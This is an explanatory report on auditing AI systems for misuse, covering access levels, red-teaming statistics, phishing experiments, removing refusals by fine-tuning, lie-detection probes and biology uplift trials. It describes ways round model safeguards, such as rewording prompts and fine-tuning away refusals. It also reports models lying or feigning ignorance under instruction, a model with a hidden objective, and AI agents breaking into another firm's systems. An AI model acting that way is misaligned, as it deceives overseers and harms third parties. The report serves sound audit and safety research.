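# Auditing AI Systems for Misuse: What Access and Disclosure Can and Cannot Reveal

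## What an auditor needs to know about misuse, and who holds the evidence

Misuse of an AI system means deliberately using it to cause harm or break the law, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a fake notice from a bank. The term does not cover a chatbot's own errors, such as giving a customer bad advice. Security specialists call the people and groups who misuse a system, or try to, threat actors. Regulators and researchers want to know how often misuse happens and how much damage it does, but the companies that build and run the systems hold much of the evidence.

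A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights. Its developer trains it by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. Most current worry about misuse concerns large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code.

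Developers offer models to the public in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of a company called the provider, and people reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. Every request passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. The provider is often the developer, but cloud hosts such as Amazon also run other firms' models for their customers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. The developer cannot see that use or recall copies that have been downloaded.

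Providers try to prevent or catch misuse with four safeguards: refusal training (teaching the model to decline certain requests), input and output filters, checks on account holders, and monitoring. Only refusal training remains when a user downloads the weights, and the user can remove it with further training.

### Four questions that "misuse" runs together

An auditor needs to know whether the model could help someone with a harmful task at all (capability), and whether the safeguards would keep that person from getting the help. The auditor also needs to know whether anyone is actually using the model this way, and how common this is among all uses or users (prevalence). The remaining questions are whether the person could do more with the model than with the other tools available (uplift), and whether anyone suffered as a result (harm).

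Phishing is an example of how widely the answers can differ. In a phishing attack, someone sends an email that appears to come from a trustworthy sender, hoping the recipient will click a link, type in a password or open an infected file. Spear phishing emails are written for one particular recipient.

The evidence on capability is good. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the 7,741 employees of a university as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, used language models to summarize the results in a short profile, picked a plausible sender and wrote an email to match. About 10.0% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by a model and 4.1% for generic emails written by a human. The process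 cost less than three cents per email.

An auditor can't learn from any of that whether a hosted service would have refused. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids cloud APIs for secrecy and runs open-weight models on private machines, so no provider's filter or account check applied. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes researchers telling ChatGPT and Llama outright to act as phishing email generators. They got about 300 emails and found only 88 good enough to use. They blamed the models' guardrails, though bad writing could have produced a similar count. The safeguards of a hosted model did little to hinder Czybik and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-4o write their generic phishing email and a set of practice emails for training the smaller models. A safeguard can spoil the results of most blunt requests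 and still do little against someone who asks more carefully.

Those emails don't show how common this kind of misuse is, because the researchers sent them all themselves. If real criminals work the way Czybik and colleagues describe, no provider's logs will contain them, so a count drawn from logs will miss them however many there are. Victims' reports are another source of evidence. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the bureau thinks these numbers could be too low. They cover all sorts of fraud besides phishing, and they depend on victims mentioning AI when they complain. Someone who thought a person had written the email would have no reason to mention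 it.

Uplift depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. A senior researcher in the university experiment also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with seven minutes for each, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. The software's click rate was less than half that. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found equal click rates of 54% for emails from human experts and fully automated ones, against 12% in a control group. But they had 101 participants across four groups, so a single click moves a group's rate by several points. In a Brigham Young University study, people fell for AI-written scams more often than human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

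Part of the near-tripling over generic emails may come from who got which email. Only staff with some public information online received the AI-personalised emails, while most of the generic ones went to staff with none. When Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to groups of about a hundred people with public profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked. The finding about volume is firmer, since the researcher needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, while the software took about 45 seconds for each on a single graphics processor. A criminal who wants thousands of tailored emails won't write them all by hand, so the realistic alternative to using AI is a generic template.

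A click also does not cause harm by itself. In the experiment, it led to a page of advice on spotting phishing. In a real attack, the victim would still have to hand over a password or run a file, and a second login check might stop the thief even then. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and how often staff report an attack, as well as clicks.

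### How watching for misuse at the provider began

The idea that a provider should look for misuse among its own customers predates ChatGPT. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues described it in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), when buying AI through an API mostly meant buying face detection, translation or speech recognition. They pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google charged per request, and so already kept some record of which customers requested what. A provider could also keep the content of requests and responses, by-products of the processing such as the numerical encoding of a face, and profiles of each customer's normal behaviour.

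Javadi and colleagues used facial recognition as their worked example. A very high rate of requests, or many faces in each image, might point to surveillance of a population. Repeated searches for one face across unrelated images might mean that a customer was tracking somebody. Frequent detection of placards alongside faces might mean that someone was screening a protest. To catch unforeseen risks, they suggested looking for customers whose usage differed from their own past usage or from that of their peers. They said that such indicators only suggest misuse. A high request rate could also come from an airport or a photo-sorting app.

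Javadi and colleagues also explained why a provider might prefer not to look for misuse. Customers may object, for commercial or other reasons. Under European data protection law, a provider may need explicit consent from the people whose sensitive data it examines, but it cannot find out who they are without examining the data. Liability law also gives a passive host some protection as long as it does not know of illegal material, so Javadi and colleagues thought providers might choose to "play dumb".

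Providers' products have changed since then, and detecting misuse now requires different evidence. A face-recognition service does one thing, so the number and timing of requests are informative. With a language model, a fraudster and a company that trains staff to spot fraud can send much the same request for a convincing bank email, so a reviewer needs to see the content, often of many requests together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as its reason for a rule it introduced on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for most business customers whose terms had previously meant that nothing was kept. Anthropic cites, as one example of an attack, sending hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Some customers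 are exempt. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on September 1 Anthropic introduced safeguards for businesses that it described as equivalent to keeping no data while still letting it police malicious use.

The cloud host's position has also changed. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out other firms' models through its Bedrock service. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised only automated checks, with no storage of prompts and no human review, and model developers had no access to what customers typed. According to InfoQ (2026), that guarantee got Bedrock through many firms' legal and procurement reviews. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic stated on its own page that the data would stay inside AWS. Securosis,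 a critic of the launch, pointed out that the two statements left it unclear who could read which data.

AWS has since published more definite terms. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, with some customers exempt until the end of 2026. AWS may review what its classifiers flag, but it does not share the stored traffic with the developer, which knows the model best. If a fraudster split a campaign between two cloud hosts, each host would hold only part of the evidence.

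### Who sees what

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches types of auditor to the access each typically has. In-house teams can see all of a system's internals (white-box access), trusted third parties can see some of them (grey-box), regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users see only inputs and outputs (black-box). The paper concludes that no single party has complete visibility. For misuse, the list of parties must also include cloud hosts and victims, and records of use matter as much as access to the model.

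| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see | Where its evidence is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, its own test results; usage logs where it is also the provider | Use of downloaded weights; prompts that a cloud host keeps to itself; what users do with the output | Capability, safeguards, prevalence on its own service |
| Cloud host | Customer accounts; whatever traffic its terms allow it to keep | How the developer trained the model; the same customer's activity elsewhere | Prevalence on its own service |
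| Government tester | The model, sometimes with internals; documents or logs that law or agreement opens | Everyday use, unless it has a right to the logs | Capability, safeguards |
| Invited auditor | Documents, test methods and controlled access to the model, as the contract allows | Anything the company leaves out of scope | Whether the company's claims hold |
| Independent researcher | Inputs and outputs of hosted models; the full weights of open-weight ones | Providers' logs and account records | Capability, safeguards |
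| Victim | The message, the call, the loss | Which model the attacker used, or whether there was one | Harm |

Gaps would remain even if everyone in the table pooled their evidence. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home appears in nobody's logs, and the victim, who sees the result, can rarely tell how the criminal made it. No one naturally holds the evidence for uplift either, because measuring it requires knowing what the same criminal would have managed without the model. No log records that, so researchers have to set up a comparison.

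### Audit, evaluation and disclosure

An evaluation tests what a model can or will do. In an audit, someone examines a system or a company in a structured way and reports whether claims or requirements are met. In a disclosure, a company releases information about itself to the public or a regulator, whether or not anyone checks it. In the phishing case, asking a model for 300 scam emails and counting the usable ones is an evaluation. If the provider publishes the number of accounts it closed for phishing, that is a disclosure. An auditor would want to know how the provider found those accounts, which traffic it never searched, and whether the filter it describes was switched on.

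Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) treats model evaluation as one of five kinds of audit. The other four examine how the developer designs training, who it lets use the system and how, how secure the system and the company are, and how the institutions around it make decisions. Vadlamani and colleagues instead separate evaluation from auditing by time, with evaluation mostly before release and auditing as continued monitoring afterwards. Their division is useful for misuse because people find new uses after release that nobody tested for. Apollo Research's is more practical for an auditor, though, because a company's model can pass every test even if nobody there reads the alerts about misuse.

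Disclosure alone is weak evidence, for reasons given by Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also avoid finding out, a temptation Javadi and colleagues noticed in liability law, because a provider that has never searched its logs can truthfully say it knows of no misuse. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want outsiders to examine a developer's models and check its claims. They add that whoever controls access to the model can effectively veto the examination, and in most cases the developer controls access.

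## Testing the model: what each level of access shows

The questions an auditor can answer about misuse depend on how much access the developer gives. An auditor who can only send requests and read replies can find out whether a given request gets a harmful answer today. Auditors need deeper access to learn what the model could do if someone trained it to stop refusing, or which of several safeguards stopped a request. No level of access to the model can show how common misuse is, how much the model adds to what misusers could already do, or how much harm results, because these depend on what people do with the model.

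### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model, usually through an API, and reads the replies. This is enough to run a fixed list of test prompts, or to have skilled people try to get the model to do something it should refuse, which is known as red-teaming. If the auditor uses the same service as everyone else, a harmful reply is strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, because a customer could have got it too. A refusal is much weaker evidence that they work, since a better prompt might have got a harmful reply.

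Refusals also hide a model's knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, on written questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it scored above the human experts. An auditor who had only the released model and took its score at face value would have concluded that it had no knowledge useful to an attacker.

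For this reason, some developers give testers a version without refusals, often called a helpful-only model. They may also let testers switch off the filters, try earlier versions saved during training (checkpoints), or read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the text going in and coming out. The written reasoning helps testers tell a refusal from a failure, because it can show whether the model worked out the answer and then declined to give it, or got lost halfway.

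A helpful-only model is the right one for measuring capability, and the public version for measuring safeguards. If a report gives a single score without naming the version tested, readers can't tell whether the score measures capability or safeguards.

Replies also vary from one run to the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes an experiment that ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single run agreed with the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and using three runs raised agreement to 95%. But a majority verdict can understate the risk of misuse, because a criminal who repeats a prompt needs only one harmful answer.

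### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor makes 300 attempts to get a harmful answer and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and none affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that is about 4.9%. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound (3/300 = 1%), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

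A success rate of 1% offers little protection against a patient person. Someone who tries 500 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^500, about 99%. The 1% is only an upper bound, and the true rate might be far lower or even zero. But if it were 0.1%, the auditor's 300 attempts would all fail 74% of the time, and the person who tries 500 times would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

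Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% takes 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur still sees some value in the suites. Zero harmful answers on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts, puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 0.57%, which is informative if the harm would otherwise appear in 1% of answers.

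Developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since they test with hundreds or thousands of prompts and then serve billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the risk after release from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that it would draw out a harmful answer, even if it had not done so yet. The chance of at least one harmful answer from n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with one term for each prompt. A few prompts carry most of the risk, so the researchers measured how the highest probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. They assumed that the prompts after release would resemble those in the test, so the method does not cover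 a criminal who learns from each refusal.

The simple arithmetic for 300 attempts holds only if they are independent, and often they aren't. People who write test prompts tend to reword one idea many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. The effect can be large in real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large.

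Skilled red-teaming departs even further from the assumption that attempts are independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has made one attempt by Kaur's count. To make 300 independent attempts this way, an auditor would have to start afresh 300 times, either with different people or with nothing carried over from earlier attempts.

The attacker's 500 tries may not be independent either. If the 1% comes from one prompt in a hundred that always works, an attacker who keeps repeating one of the other ninety-nine will never succeed. An attacker who learns from earlier tries is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider closes after twenty tries is less likely to. The 99% figure applies to an attacker who keeps drawing new prompts from the same pool as the auditor and is never stopped.

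That pool may also differ from what attackers send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But those messages came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the providers can easily check whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

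An auditor can learn more from fewer attempts by first trying the method on a model known to have the dangerous capability. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable (90%) as if it is dangerous (10%). A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence on whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a campaign failed because the model is safe or because the testers were weak.

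### The case for looking inside

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models were, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was inadequate. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can rule out a failure. Black-box testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

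In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. They took more seriously the concern that access could leak secrets, and proposed "de facto white-box access", where auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. They also wanted every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

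Auditors can answer some questions without deep access to a model. To show that a public chatbot will write a scam email, an auditor only needs to get it to write one. Deeper access matters for showing that the chatbot won't write one however cleverly people ask, which is usually the claim a developer wants an audit to support.

Practice has moved slowly since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) likewise found that most outside testers worked through an API, some with model versions that don't refuse requests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the depth of access a central difficulty and finds little agreement on how to run outside assessments.

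### Grey-box access: some internal signals

A grey-box auditor may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 replies, a black-box auditor would have to ask thousands of times to notice it. An auditor with the probabilities can use a single pass through the model to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is. Jones and colleagues measured most of their rare misuse behaviours this way. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can give the same instructions in countless others. To check their results on harmful answers in general, they had to sample replies repeatedly, which took far more computation.

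Seeing how the filters responded also helps an auditor, because an outside tester can see that a request was blocked but not what blocked it. The auditor may find that the model wrote a full answer and only an output filter stopped it. In that case, anyone using the same model through a service without that filter would have got the answer.

### Fine-tuning and white-box access

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional examples. A developer can offer it through an API without handing over the weights. Auditors can use it to remove a model's refusals and see what the model can do without them. For an open-weight model, it is also the most realistic test, because attackers can fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this and calls for testing a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify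 the model.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, then trained it to do well in hacking competitions and, with a web browser, in biology. The resulting model was very good at written biology questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Overall, it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its high-risk threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights of gpt-oss.

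This test was more demanding than measuring how often the released model refuses, which is what developers of open-weight models had usually reported, and few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, using the methods of mid-2025. The weights are now permanently available, so someone with better methods or data can later get more capability out of the same model, which a test before release can't measure. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that tests that change only the inputs give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that tests that alter the model itself give more cautious estimates.

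White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights, its activations (the numbers passed between its layers) and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The auditor can use these to search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts, and to look for signs of what information the model has learned.

White-box access may also give some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. If a white-box auditor found no way to tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence, because the chatbot can hardly adapt to a difference it doesn't represent internally. For misuse, the equivalent would be to show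 that a model has no usable knowledge of how to make a certain weapon. Whether the model refused would then matter much less. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, so failing to find the knowledge would not prove that it was missing.

### Information about training and safeguards

An auditor can learn a good deal without direct access to the model. Casper and colleagues call information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box access". If auditors know which dangerous topics the training data covered, they can guess which capabilities the model may have. If they know how a filter works and where it has failed before, they can concentrate on its likely weak points.

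Information about training also lets someone check whether a precaution worked. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models then did about equally well in biology, which suggests that the cut did little to reduce gpt-oss's knowledge of the subject. To make this comparison, the researchers needed to know how OpenAI had trained both models and to be able to retrain them.

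Government testers seem to get the most access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access at various stages of a model's development. According to CyberScoop, the two companies' arrangements with the governments also covered training data. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than a fairly basic outline of its training data. The two accounts may well be compatible, because "access to training data" can mean anything from a list of topics to the files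 themselves.

### Three access levels, and a week to use them

Charnock and colleagues sorted these arrangements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They wanted to make the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more specific. The Code requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means.

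| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time before release | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and replies; versions without refusals; checkpoints; written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
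| AL2 | Fine-tuning; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; filter responses | Detailed settings and tool configurations; how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals; unrestricted methods of retraining; the filters themselves | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

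Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires, AL2 as the current state of the art, and AL3 as going beyond anything companies had tried with outside evaluators. They acknowledge that the Code allows other readings. They also place fine-tuning on the auditor's own data in the grey-box category, whereas Casper and colleagues had put fine-tuning with white-box methods. Two reports that both mention grey-box access may therefore describe quite different tests.

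Companies gave outside evaluators much less time than even AL1 calls for. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days.

In a week, testers can run existing tests and notice obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests for a new model, build the software that helps it work through long tasks, or repeat the tests that went wrong. They have ample time to run 300 stock prompts, but not nearly enough for skilled people to carry out 300 new campaigns. If they find no problems after a week, the main reason may be that they had too little time.

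Charnock and colleagues think deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation, because word probabilities, for example, give precise results from fewer samples. In general, though, they don't think one form of access can replace another. They argue that deliberately hidden behaviours stay very hard to find from outside, even for someone with the entire training dataset.

### How much does each extra step of access buy?

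In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the question of substitutes experimentally. In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job with whatever information it had. They varied three things an auditor may be short of: access to the model, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the probe). They ran each combination 64 times.

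| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer who returns the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
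| Detect lies by a language model | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | 1,186 to 30,000 parameters |

In the fairness task, access to the internals helped little, reducing the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was large enough to use them. This is expected because the quantity being estimated is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without seeing the internals.

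The second task simulated a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite verdict. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer then added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little, and probe size made little difference beyond the smallest probes.

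For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which language models had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, so nearly all the benefit came from a small part of full access.

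More data only partly made up for lacking that first layer. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, probes scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035. Results also varied by model. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept improving scores and more data could make up for having no hidden layers. An access rule based on Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

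The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one case, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. In that case, probes with access to hidden layers scored slightly worse than those using word probabilities alone, and more training data often lowered the scores too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the richer information let the probes learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

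None of the three tasks measures misuse, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny, with five inputs each. Some of the logic may still apply to misuse. The share of harmful requests that a service refuses is an average over outputs, like the fairness gap, so an auditor estimating it would probably gain more from extra queries than from inspecting the model's internals. The lie detection results suggest that a detector trained on known misuse may miss new kinds. In one of the unfamiliar lies, a user states a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer. An auditor testing for dangerous knowledge would record a false negative if they believed the model.

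Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams examine a language model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team with only API access did not. This supports Casper's side, though it's hard to say how strongly. Either the weights or the training data alone might have been enough. Also, a hidden objective is part of the model, whereas misuse starts with a user's intentions. The closest parallel in misuse is a model in which somebody has planted a behaviour for later use.

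### Problems that more access may not solve

Auditors may test a different system from the one people use. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and noted that their numbers were not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which came from the released version. In that case the two versions had similar abilities. The difference can be larger for a hosted model, because customers use it with filters, standing instructions and tools, any of which the provider can change without changing the weights. A web browser alone can substantially raise a model's scores on tests of dangerous biology, so a test without one may understate the risk from a service that has one. Giving auditors more time can increase the difference, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may change a good deal during the 20 business days before its release.

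Even auditors inside the company may not get access to the model they need to test. In July and August 2026, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* both report that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

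A company under audit can also shape the evidence. Researchers have shown that companies can manipulate fairness audits, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors should test whether the evidence is faithful. A company can also influence the findings without faking anything, by choosing which version of the model to provide or which questions are in scope. At OpenAI, the researchers kept to seven questions agreed in advance, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report.

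Deeper access makes outright deception harder, since a developer would have to invent many layers of consistent internal activity instead of changing one answer. Goyal and colleagues think that catching such a forgery would take a sophisticated probe and many samples. The developer in their simulation sent real internal signals from the wrong input, so their scores don't show how well a probe would detect invented signals. An auditor who runs the weights on a separate machine no longer has to trust the developer's replies, but still has to trust that customers get the same weights.

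An auditor can partly check whether the released model is the one they audited by repeating some of the tests through an ordinary customer account. They will notice if the public service answers requests that the audited version refused, but matching refusals could still come from a different model.

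## Trials with people: measuring how much a model helps

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group gets the model plus ordinary tools such as a search engine, while the control group gets only the ordinary tools. Graders then score each person's work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or persistent than people who don't. In large groups, random assignment tends to even out those differences, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap in scores to the model.

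### Ratios and differences

Absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀ and relative uplift is p₁ / p₀, where p₁ is the share of people with the model who succeed and p₀ is the share of the control group who succeed. The two measures can give very different impressions. If 1 person in 1,000 can do a hard task unaided and 4 in 1,000 can do it with a model, the relative uplift is 4, which sounds alarming, but the absolute uplift is 0.3 percentage points. On an easier task, the model might raise the success rate from 40% to 60%, a relative uplift of only 1.5 but an absolute uplift of 20 percentage points.

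If 10,000 people tried each task, the model would add 30 successes on the hard one and 2,000 on the easy one. Thirty extra successes would be a catastrophe if the task were building a biological weapon, but would matter little if it were setting up a scam website. So a regulator who hears that a model "quadruples" someone's chances also needs to know the chances without it, how many people are likely to try, and how much damage each success does.

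### Biology on paper and at the bench

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written biology tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026; an RCT is a randomised controlled trial) that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into working experiments. The best-known earlier trials had involved only written tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two from 2024. The research institute RAND found no significant uplift among 15 teams, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 had at most a mild effect on 100 experts and students.

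*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran it for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Using harmless stand-ins, participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

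Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The absolute uplift was about −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval covers roughly the true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The models could have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about two and a half, so we can't conclude from the trial that they were useless.

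Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect that gap. If the true baseline is 6.6%, detecting even a doubling would take roughly 350 people per group by the same formula.

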